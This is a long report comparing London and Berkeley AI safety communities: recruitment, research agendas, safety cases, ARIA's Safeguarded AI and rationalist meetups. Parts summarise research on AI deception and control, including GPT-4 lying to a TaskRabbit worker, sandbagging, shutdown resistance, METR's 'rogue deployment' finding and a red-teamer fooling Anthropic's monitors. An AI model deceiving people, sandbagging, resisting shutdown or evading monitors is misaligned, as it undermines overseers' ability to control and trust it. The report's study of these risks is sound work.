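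MATS has figures for far more people, but they combine Berkeley, London and remote applicants. Based on the table in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women made up 31% of the summer 2026 applicants whose gender was recorded, up from 24% three cohorts earlier. Gender was missing for more than a third of the summer 2026 applicants. Mentors judged 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women good enough for a place. The gap could easily be due to chance, and women did slightly better than men in two of the previous three cohorts.

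The figures on degrees are less reliable. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified, but its table mostly contradicts this. The share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, then fell to 8% in summer 2026. The categories for that cohort add up to only about 75%, so missing data may explain the fall.

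None of these figures covers policy fellows in Washington or students in Boston. The UK's AI Security Institute asks applicants for diversity information, but its *Careers* page gives no breakdown of staff by gender, age or nationality. Its policy staff presumably include a higher share of British nationals than its researchers do, because the civil service's nationality rules apply to non-technical jobs.

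### The complaint that AI safety is insular

Academics have long complained that AI safety researchers mostly talk to one another. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares academics' reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion.

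In 2023 Krueger described the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Many posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

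Researchers had practical reasons to avoid journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in a field that changes this quickly. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots.

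Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Friendships and romantic relationships between funders, nonprofit researchers and company staff also make it harder for people to criticise one another's work, or at least to look impartial when they do.

This evidence is only testimony, and Krueger and Saphra work close enough to the field to have a stake in how it treats academics. Still, Transformer had little to gain by criticising a network that Coefficient Giving, the source of most of its funding, helped to build. Publishing habits may already be changing in London, where LASR Labs requires every team of trainees to submit a paper.

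### Have new employers widened the pool?

In its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI invited researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners' fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

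About 93% of the applicants got no grant, and applying for one doesn't mean someone has joined the field. Those who won grants may return to their old subjects when the money runs out. According to the programme's website, the institute is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

Anthropic contributed to this programme, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of its £27 million, about a fifth. Public funding therefore doesn't always make researchers independent of the companies whose products they may need to criticise.

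The training programmes have stronger ties to the older network. Coefficient Giving gave £817,200 to ARENA and also funded LASR, LISA and the student groups in Boston. MATS says more than 200 of its alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, RAND, METR and Apollo. A government tester in London may therefore have trained on the same fellowship as the company researcher whose model they are testing.

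MATS also relies on established researchers to decide who gets in. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people offered to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 trainees, but MATS expected to take only 80. MATS chose the mentors partly on advice from experts in the field, and the mentors then had a large say in choosing the trainees. This is a sensible way to judge unusual research, but it gives established researchers two chances to screen out people whose ideas they dislike.

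In 2026 MATS made the early stages of selection more centralised and partly anonymous, with a language model scoring applications, but personal contact still mattered. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* examines 14 people who had failed the central assessment but had already trained with one mentor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Mentors ranked 57% of them as candidates for a place, mostly through Nanda's separate process, compared with 11% of another 118 applicants who had advanced despite low scores. Nanda may have favoured people he knew, or he may have seen ability that the scoring missed, and either would put applicants without such a contact at a disadvantage.

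The claim that one network recruits in every city is therefore mostly true of fellowships and small research nonprofits, but less true of the AI Security Institute. The institute is publicly funded, and civil service rules require it to list the selection criteria for its jobs. Many of its best-known technical staff came from the older network, including Jade Leung from the Future of Humanity Institute and Xander Davies from the Boston student groups, though its staff with experience of intelligence work and government mostly came from elsewhere.

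### What employers say they need

Late in 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, safety businesses and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical research, and fewer were about policy. MATS chose the organisations from its knowledge of the field, so employers outside its network were less likely to be included.

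The research groups mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so groups look for recruits who need little help, even when they have money to hire more. Employers also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and judge how much work each one needs.

Most groups currently want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, but most of the technical organisations expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine work. Experienced engineers already get more from AI coding tools than beginners do, because they notice and correct bad code. That favours the mid-career engineers ARENA attracted in January over new graduates. But when a reader asked, MATS hadn't formally checked whether employers' predictions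 in an earlier MATS study had come true.

Policy employers, by contrast, wanted people who knew which agencies do what, how Congress differs from the executive branch and how officials make policy, and they met technically strong candidates who didn't. They also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, work with opponents and accept partial victories. A civil servant or congressional aide is more likely to have learned these things than a long-time LessWrong user. The institute's technical jobs seem closer to those in research groups, since its red team also wants people who have published and can direct their own work.

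Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. This makes it hard for good people from other fields to get a first job, even if nobody intends to exclude them.

Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. Trials could help outsiders prove themselves, though someone with a full-time job can't easily take a month off. Another proposal was for fellowship mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each trainee. That would give employers better information, but it would also make a fellowship with a well-known mentor even more important. MATS is enthusiastic about the idea, but it would also benefit from it, which is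 a reason for some caution.

### What outsiders add, and what they may lack

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the AI Security Institute showed one benefit of a different background. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Scientists were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see.

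Summerfield and his co-authors thought some scheming research had similar faults. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked a proper comparison and described models as if they had human intentions. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf. In another study, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which could be either deliberate underperformance or ordinary obedience.

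They proposed a check for experiments in which researchers give a model two conflicting orders, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and treat any refusal to shut down as alarming. Researchers could also give the model equally contradictory orders about recommending desserts. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues suspected that groupthink was part of the problem, because a small, close-knit set of authors had written most of the papers. The early work still has some value, because a single example can prove that a behaviour is possible, even if it can't show how often it occurs. Apollo and OpenAI made much better comparisons in their attempt to train scheming out of two models, published two months after the criticism, though they must have planned those comparisons before it appeared.

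The older community was studying deceptive AI when most academics considered the subject eccentric, and the field would have started years later if it had waited for their approval. Recruiting people one already knows also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that taking on people he knew was much easier than vetting strangers.

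Specialists can also teach outsiders. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that more than 400 civil servants have taken a course that Wallich, a former institute employee, developed there with a colleague. Wallich now runs a fellowship at Constellation in Berkeley, bringing experience from the institute back to California.

The main risk in recruiting widely is that newcomers may not share the field's purpose. The skills ARENA teaches are equally useful for making AI more powerful, so it selects people partly on how likely they are to work on safety afterwards. This is reasonable, but it favours people who already agree that the danger is serious, and sceptics like those who questioned the scheming research may be less likely to get in.

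## Whether London and Berkeley pursue different research

Britain and the Bay Area have AI safety movements with "distinct identities and priorities", according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*. The essay gives no examples. The claim could mean that researchers in London and Berkeley study different topics, use different methods, write for different audiences or hold different beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Published research plans are good evidence of topics, methods and audiences, but weaker evidence of beliefs.

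### Seven research agendas

The table compares four organisations in Berkeley with three in London, based mainly on their plans and reports from 2025 and 2026. The main source for the AI Security Institute (AISI) is its *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025. Apollo's entry includes a project to build monitors that can spot scheming without seeing inside a model. The project is listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

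| Organisation | Main topics | Main methods | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | How to stop the development of superintelligence | Drafting an international agreement and ways to verify it | Governments |
| METR, Berkeley | Whether AI agents could escape human control; AI's ability to do AI research | Tests, monitoring experiments, reviews of whole companies | AI companies and governments |
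| Redwood Research, Berkeley | Control, meaning safeguards that work even if an AI system tries to get round them | Experiments in which one side defends and the other attacks | AI companies |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), Berkeley | Why neural networks behave as they do | Mathematics | Alignment researchers |
| AISI, London | Hacking, dangerous science, crime, manipulation, loss of control, alignment | Tests, attacks on safeguards, safety cases, theory | British and other governments; AI companies |
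| Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, London and the Bay Area | Supervising systems that know more than people; reading models' reasoning; misuse | Experiments, theory, safeguards for Gemini | Google's developers and other AI companies |
| Apollo Research, London | Scheming | Tests and monitors | AI companies |

All seven groups work on loss of human control. AISI covers the widest range of topics, including crime. The groups in both cities run experiments on current models, except for MIRI and ARC, which have little in common with each other.

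MIRI now aims to halt the development of increasingly general AI models, according to its *Technical Governance*. Under its preferred plan, governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and later use it to halt work on frontier AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

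ARC is looking for a mathematical way to predict a model's behaviour from its internal numbers and how they formed in training, without relying on samples of its answers. Ordinary testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion prompts, a tester who tries a million has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the group's turn that year to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, calls some of the mathematics strong but finds its value for safety unclear.

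These two Berkeley groups also disagree about how great the danger is. MIRI (2026) says that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% to 30% in *Returning to ARC*. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk by a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

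Opinions in London vary too. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubts that disaster is the default outcome, while UK AISI's alignment team writes that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond AGI. These statements answer different questions, so they don't establish a London view to compare with a Berkeley one. A fair comparison would ask researchers in both cities the same questions, but MIRI and ARC disagree enough to make a single Berkeley view unlikely.

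### Safety cases

The method most closely associated with London is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, and the nuclear, aviation and railway industries also use safety cases. British officials knew the method long before anyone applied it to chatbots, because British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

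Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example for hacking. The authors came from GovAI and AISI. Their main claim is that releasing a certain model would create no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the argument divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check:

1. Cyberattacks are either of a known kind or of a new kind, and the developer must deal with both.
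2. For known kinds, the developer lists who might attack, how and what target, then concentrates on the easiest attacks. In the example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in hacking looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.
3. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as "capture the flag" exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It also sets a limit: the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
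4. The developer runs the tests and shows that the model stayed below the limit.

The evidence includes the scores, experiments showing how well people of each skill level do without the model, and records of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Outsiders should review this evidence. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it must show that it watches for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if they appear, and can quickly take the model offline.

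The weakest assumption is probably that a model which fails the tests can't help a real attacker. Testers under commercial pressure may be tempted to choose tasks on which the model does badly. A hostile government may have a private collection of software flaws that would let it get far more help from the model than the testers did. The model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of this, but a developer would need to check again for each new generation.

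They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions give probabilities. Probabilities could make a safety case look much less reassuring. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

An argument that a model is too weak to do harm also stops working when models improve. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, so its developer could hardly have relied on this template. The alternatives, which are harder to demonstrate, are to argue that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

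Safety cases appeal to governments mainly because the developer has to explain why its system is safe. Officials don't need a separate rule for each safety technique, which helps when companies use different techniques and change them often. Officials can also look for the most doubtful assumption in a safety case and ask an independent team to challenge it. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are, for now, most useful for decisions inside companies. A government would need a law to require them for every frontier model.

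AISI also uses unfinished safety cases to decide what research to do. Its alignment team sketches the argument a developer would need to make that a future system is safe, finds the claims that lack support, and looks for people who can work on them. The sketch for debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, depends on four claims: the training game rewards correct answers, the models have learned to play it well, they behave similarly in real use, and being right most of the time is good enough.

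The fourth claim looks particularly hard to defend. A model that is right 99.9% of the time still makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million answers. If the mistakes are random, people may be able to tolerate them. But UK AISI acknowledges that a capable model with harmful goals could make its mistakes when they matter most.

Safety cases are no longer unique to London. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included versions of them in their plans for more capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which reconsiders the foundations of the method, states that frontier developers have adopted the current approach. METR also planned to begin work on safety cases for alignment in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

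### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has also paid for a much more ambitious attempt to prove that AI is safe. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad.

His plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. If an AI were to help run a power grid, people and AI systems would first write a mathematical model of the grid. They would then write a specification, for example that the AI's decisions must not raise the probability of a blackout by more than a stated amount compared with doing nothing. The AI would have to supply a certificate, mathematical evidence that its proposed decisions meet the specification. A small, trusted program would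 check the certificate, and the gatekeeper would allow only decisions that passed.

People wouldn't have to trust the AI that produced the certificate, because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its target every second. The square of the deviation then falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the grid must settle towards the target. Engineers call a quantity that proves stability in this way a Lyapunov function. Writing one by hand for a neural network that controls a real grid may be hopeless, but an AI might be able to learn one that a simple program could check.

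A proof of this kind applies only to the mathematical model, so the guarantee doesn't cover a type of equipment failure that the model leaves out. The AI can also satisfy the specification and still do harm if the specification omits something people care about. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, accepts these limits in the revised plan of May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects people to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the work of finding proofs.

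The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a nonprofit that would train AI systems to use the tools. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine learning part and moved the money to the tools.

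Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He now expected general models to soon acquire most of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. He told colleagues that he would probably have rejected every team, and ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop. METR, whose tests helped to change this British programme, is a Berkeley nonprofit.

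ARIA then cancelled the next funding round for physical systems such as energy networks and shifted the programme's applications to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chatbot, but companies were already making powerful models widely available. Ammann also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to use AI to write important software along with proofs that the software is secure. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall to protect internet connections between critical systems.

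So far ARIA has reported more preparation than results. It has funded all the work on tools, including six teams studying how specifications can reflect what the public wants. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The team is now working with companies to test AI tools that could cut costs and deliver more medicines on time. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* doesn't report any system in everyday use with the kind of guarantee the programme set out to demonstrate.

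The agency hasn't yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity competition, which closed on 1 July 2026. It has since opened another, in which teams will build software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. With about a year left, the programme could still produce some secure software, which would be useful as AI gets better at hacking. In an earlier programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, proven software withstood determined attacks, including on a manned helicopter.

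ARIA was probably right to stop paying for abilities that others were about to develop anyway. But secure software protects society from some uses of AI without making a frontier model more trustworthy. The original plan would have dealt with loss of control more directly, if it had worked and companies had agreed to use it.

### City or employer?

London and Berkeley have different kinds of employer, so simply comparing their research can't show whether location matters. A better test is to compare similar organisations in different places.

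METR does much the same job in Berkeley as AISI does in London. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

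For this report, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning.

All of this would fit easily into AISI's agenda. The biggest difference in topics is AISI's research on crime. A government has to worry about crime wherever its researchers work, whereas METR can choose to concentrate on loss of control.

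Location may have a larger effect on access. METR obtained unpublished details of the models' design and of how the companies use AI internally, while AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. All four companies have their headquarters in the Bay Area, and being nearby probably makes it easier to build trust with them. METR's nonprofit status may also have helped.

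METR's work also overlaps with that of Google DeepMind's London researchers. In 2025 METR asked models to solve a hard problem in one science while convincing a monitor that they were working on another. Monitors that could read the models' reasoning were very effective, mainly because the models nearly always wrote down their plan to deceive. Shah's team had already argued that models would do this on difficult tasks. His team recruits in both London and San Francisco for a single research agenda.

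Alignment theory also doesn't divide neatly into London and Berkeley schools. UK AISI's alignment team wants proofs that a training method will produce honest AI if it has enough data, time and computing power. ARC starts from explanations of individual networks, but both groups are looking for assurances that testing can't provide. AISI lists two of ARC's problems among the mathematical problems it most wants solved, including one about the idea that surprising patterns in a computation always have an explanation.

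Money from London also pays for theory in California. According to UK AISI, its £27 million grant programme, the Alignment Project, supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. The programme is large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The British-led fund has roughly three times as much, though to spend over more than one year.

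UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. This is the best evidence that London and Berkeley have different priorities. But a private funder in Berkeley could have made the same choice, and several of the project's backers are American companies and donors.

Campaigners in the two cities also hold similar views. Connor Leahy in London opposes the development of superintelligence, as MIRI does in Berkeley. Geoffrey Irving changed his mind about independent research after moving from DeepMind to AISI, both in London, which suggests that his employer influenced his view more than his city did. In *Reflections on AISI* he blames his earlier opinion partly on his "AI lab blinders".

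On this evidence, most of the difference in research comes from the employer. The city still matters because some employers can't move. London has more work on national security, safety cases and mathematical proof because AISI and ARIA are there. Berkeley has nonprofits that are free to demand a halt to AI development or to spend years on a theory with a one-in-ten chance of success. Even so, an evaluator or theorist would work on much the same questions in either place.

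The comparison covers only seven organisations, and mostly the work they choose to publish. AISI says it keeps some of its methods and objectives secret. Its secret work is more likely to concern national security than alignment theory, so publishing it would probably make the government's agenda look more distinctive.

### Shared people, money and forums

Research in the two cities also has common origins. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, while working at OpenAI in San Francisco. Debate later became central to AISI's work on alignment. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the 2024 paper that set out the ideas behind Safeguarded AI, as did Dalrymple and Ammann.

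The groups still work together. AISI has collaborated on safety cases with Redwood in Berkeley and with Apollo in London. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, Shah of DeepMind and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood helped write a paper on safety cases for scheming. AISI has used a METR dataset to test how reliably monitors detect bad behaviour. METR also gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office, and Christiano spends one day a week at the American government's testing centre.

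London and Berkeley are connected closely enough that a useful idea can spread from one to the other within days. Coefficient Giving funds organisations in both cities and fellowships that train people for both. When AISI's alignment team posted its agenda on LessWrong, one of the first commenters didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving. Irving has also commented on drafts of ARC's research.

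These links help the groups build on each other's work, but they also make agreement between London and Berkeley less convincing. If AISI and METR both conclude that monitoring works, for example, they may have relied on the same data and assumptions.

Irving's planned nonprofit in the Bay Area will be another test of whether research directions depend more on the researchers or on where they work. If it pursues approaches similar to those he supported at AISI, he will have taken part of London's alignment agenda to California.

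## Rationalist social life outside Berkeley

AI safety employers have brought a few hundred jobs to London, but the city still seems to lack much of the social life of Berkeley's rationalists. In 2023 a LessWrong user visiting London was surprised to find so little rationalist community there, since many Londoners read the website and the city's effective altruists seemed very active. The visitor wrote that people who simply turn up in the Bay Area get invited to something interesting every week. London had rationalist meetups, but they felt different to the visitor and didn't lead to such regular invitations.

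The visitor suggested three possible reasons. Berkeley had a head start, and geography might matter more to communities than the visitor had expected. Berkeley also had Lightcone, whereas Britain had several effective altruist organisations but no rationalist equivalent. Finally, British people might be less weird.

### What Berkeley has

Most rationalist communities begin with a regular meetup, where people often discuss essays read beforehand. Some also hold a winter solstice ceremony of songs and speeches, a tradition that rationalists in New York started in 2011. A few have shared houses and their own venue. In an unofficial 2023 survey of LessWrong readers, only 14% of respondents went to meetups regularly and 18% had ever been to a solstice ceremony. Outside such events, 73% did not see other community members in person as part of everyday life.

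AI jobs alone don't seem to create a rationalist community. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, but *PSA*, a LessWrong post from after the start of the pandemic, warns newcomers that the rationalists are across the bay in Berkeley and Oakland. San Francisco loses rationalists to Berkeley more easily than other cities do because the move is so short. A 45-minute train ride keeps people away from casual events, so some live in Berkeley and put up with awful commutes.

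Jobs and group houses both play a part in this. A surprising number of people in the community work for rationalist or similar nonprofits, mostly on Berkeley's side of the bay. One person who had lived in all three cities said that a group house was the best way into the community. After moving to San Francisco and out of group houses, this person stopped meeting new arrivals, though this was partly because the person already had enough friends.

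Another reply listed benefits of a large community, including a rationalist choir, songs everyone knows and a wide choice of partners for picky people. A member of the group in Portland, Oregon, which had about 20 regulars, doubted that 200 would be much better. London may therefore not need a community as large as Berkeley's, though it does need people who see one another often.

### London by 2026

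London's main discussion group, London Rationalish, meets monthly, usually in the east or centre of the city. In *2025-10-12* (philh, 2025), the host announces the purchase of a flat called Periscope and invites everyone there for the next meetup, with one reading about mountain climbing. In 2026 the group also met at Arkhipov, a shared house where some members live, to discuss terrorism, insurgency and the power of fiction (*London rationalish meetup*).

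Readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, meet in London twice a year at Newspeak House, an events venue. It has also hosted an evening for alignment researchers, which the undated *Paperclip Club AI Safety Meetup* advertises as a chance to make friends. The organisers described London's scene as small but growing, and thought most researchers had had little opportunity to meet people from other labs.

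London has regular meetups, at least one shared house and a venue that rationalists can use. The flat, the house and Newspeak House are all in or near Bethnal Green in east London, so a regular could live within walking distance of all three, as many people do in Berkeley. It is less clear how much of this is new, since the visitor in 2023 knew that meetups took place. A monthly discussion is also much less frequent than the weekly invitations that the visitor missed.

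London's effective altruists have more organised events to choose from. Their shared calendar included EA UK's *EA Global* listing for the movement's 2026 conference in the city. Volunteers also run smaller events. One, who posts as JDLC, announced that the quarterly coworking sessions started by Gemma Paterson would continue in 2026 with more emphasis on planning. These events are mostly for getting things done, so people who want to spend a Sunday afternoon debating a topic such as mountaineering would probably prefer Periscope.

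### New York, Boston and Berlin

In a comment quoted in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, a 2018 essay by an organiser in Vancouver, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that New York's rationalist community collapsed for years after most of its leading members moved to Berkeley. He said it recovered, but then nearly lost its only group space when two more important members left. Mowshowitz had strong views about Berkeley's recruitment, so this is one side of the story.

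New York has since kept its community but has not become a major centre of AI safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), a worldwide list of meetups for the blog's readers, includes one in a Manhattan park and another in a Brooklyn flat.

The Boston area's spring meetup was in a park in Cambridge, with pizza, and children and pets were welcome. One of its three organisers, Skyler, also coordinates the worldwide programme and helped to host the Berkeley meetup. A group in Northampton, in western Massachusetts, has met since 2018 without any help from safety employers. It now usually meets every other Saturday and typically attracts four to six people, or seven or eight on a good night.

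Europe's best-known rationalist gathering, the LessWrong Community Weekend, takes over a lakeside youth hostel on the edge of Berlin for four days. Participants fill six wall-sized planners with more than 100 workshops, talks and other activities, according to *LessWrong Community Weekend 2024*. That year's event was for 250 people, and *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025* and *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026* both advertised "250+". The number may be steady because the hostel has a limited number of beds. It doesn't measure how many rationalists live in Berlin, since people come from all over Europe and beyond.

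The spring meetup in a Berlin park is a better guide to the local scene. Applied Rationality Berlin's *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* predicted that 25 to 50 people would come, as in previous years. Sydney's organisers usually get 10 to 30, and Ottawa's expected one or two dozen. Ottawa's rationalists also meet every week, more often than London Rationalish. Nobody seems to publish comparable figures for London, New York or Boston, or for recent winter solstices in any of the four cities.

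These comparisons help to assess the visitor's three explanations. Lightcone's paid staff and campus clearly help Berkeley, but volunteers with no marketing budget run the Berlin weekend, so a city can hold a large event without an organisation like Lightcone. A venue and staff probably matter more for weekly events. Berkeley's head start looks more important, because newcomers can join existing houses and friendships. The British culture explanation is the hardest to test, and nothing in the meetup lists supports it. The spring 2026 list has 11 British cities and 14 German ones, about one per six million people in each country.

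### Is the wider community growing?

The number of cities listed for the worldwide meetups has changed little since 2023. *Meetups Everywhere 2023* lists 183 cities, and *Meetups Everywhere 2024* lists 171. *Meetups Everywhere 2025* and the spring 2026 list each have more than 180. A listed meetup may still attract few people or none. The organiser in Baghdad asked people to get in touch beforehand because nobody had come to several earlier attempts.

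The LessWrong reader surveys give a rough idea of where members live. The 2022 figures are from *2022 Survey Results*, and the later ones are from the same series:

| Survey | Responses | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 51.1% | 10.8% (20 people) | 5.9% (11) |
| 2023 | 558 | 49.6% | 6.2% (34) | 6.7% (37) |
| 2024 | 279 | 49.3% | 6.9% (19) | 5.8% (16) |

Britain's share of respondents fell while London's safety employers were growing fastest, but there were so few British respondents that the fall could easily be due to chance. The number of responses, which exceeded 3,000 in 2016, also depends heavily on how much the organiser advertises the survey. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) calls its demographic data the best view of who is in the community, which is probably true, but the data give a poor view of London. At most, the surveys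 are evidence against a large influx of LessWrong readers into Britain.

### Do safety jobs renew local groups?

By one account, safety jobs sustain rationalist groups by bringing in people who already read LessWrong and giving existing members a reason to stay. In the 2010s, a rationalist in London who wanted to work on AI risk might well have left for Berkeley, but someone in that position can now join the AI Security Institute and still host the monthly meetup.

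The institute and Anthropic alone have about 160 technical and safety staff in London. If one in ten of them came to London Rationalish, the group would gain 16 people, more than many London flats can comfortably hold. The group was still meeting in members' homes in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that no such influx has happened, although two of those homes, Periscope and Arkhipov, may be larger than most.

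Seattle's history offers some support for this. According to the Vancouver organiser, the Seattle community lost at least six members to Berkeley in less than two years, including some of its organisers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. Enthusiasm for effective altruism then brought in many new people who cared about existential risk. The two communities effectively merged, and by 2018 they were thriving again. However, the new members came because of a shared cause rather than for local safety jobs.

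Berkeley is the strongest example of work and social life supporting each other. *LessOnline 2026* (nomagicpill, 2026) describes a festival there where employees of frontier AI companies had dinner with hedge fund founders and cinematographers, and students talked late into the night wrapped in blankets. But Berkeley had its community before most of the AI companies existed, so it isn't evidence that the jobs came before the friendships.

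### Or do work events replace them?

The competing account is that professional life displaces rationalist social life. A safety researcher in London might share meals with other groups at LISA, attend FAR AI's two-day *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) and go to an effective altruism conference. After these, they may not want to spend a Sunday in another discussion, whether about AI or anything else.

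Something similar happened in Vancouver. Rationalists there came back from CFAR workshops in California excited, then grew depressed because they couldn't recreate the experience at home. Many of them left for at least two local effective altruist organisations, and those who didn't join lost touch with the rationalist community. A commenter on the essay objected that people in Berkeley felt the same slump after workshops, and that the thriving Berkeley community the Vancouver group envied existed only at the workshops.

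Four years later, the same organiser, who no longer ran rationalist groups, wrote in *Changes in Community Dynamics* that resentment of Berkeley seemed to have faded and that effective altruism had become the main reason people moved. Large organisations in the Bay Area and Oxford were increasingly hiring people who had proved themselves by running local groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism advertised its grants for community builders as preparation for other jobs. A London organiser who takes a local job stays in the city but may have fewer evenings free for organising.

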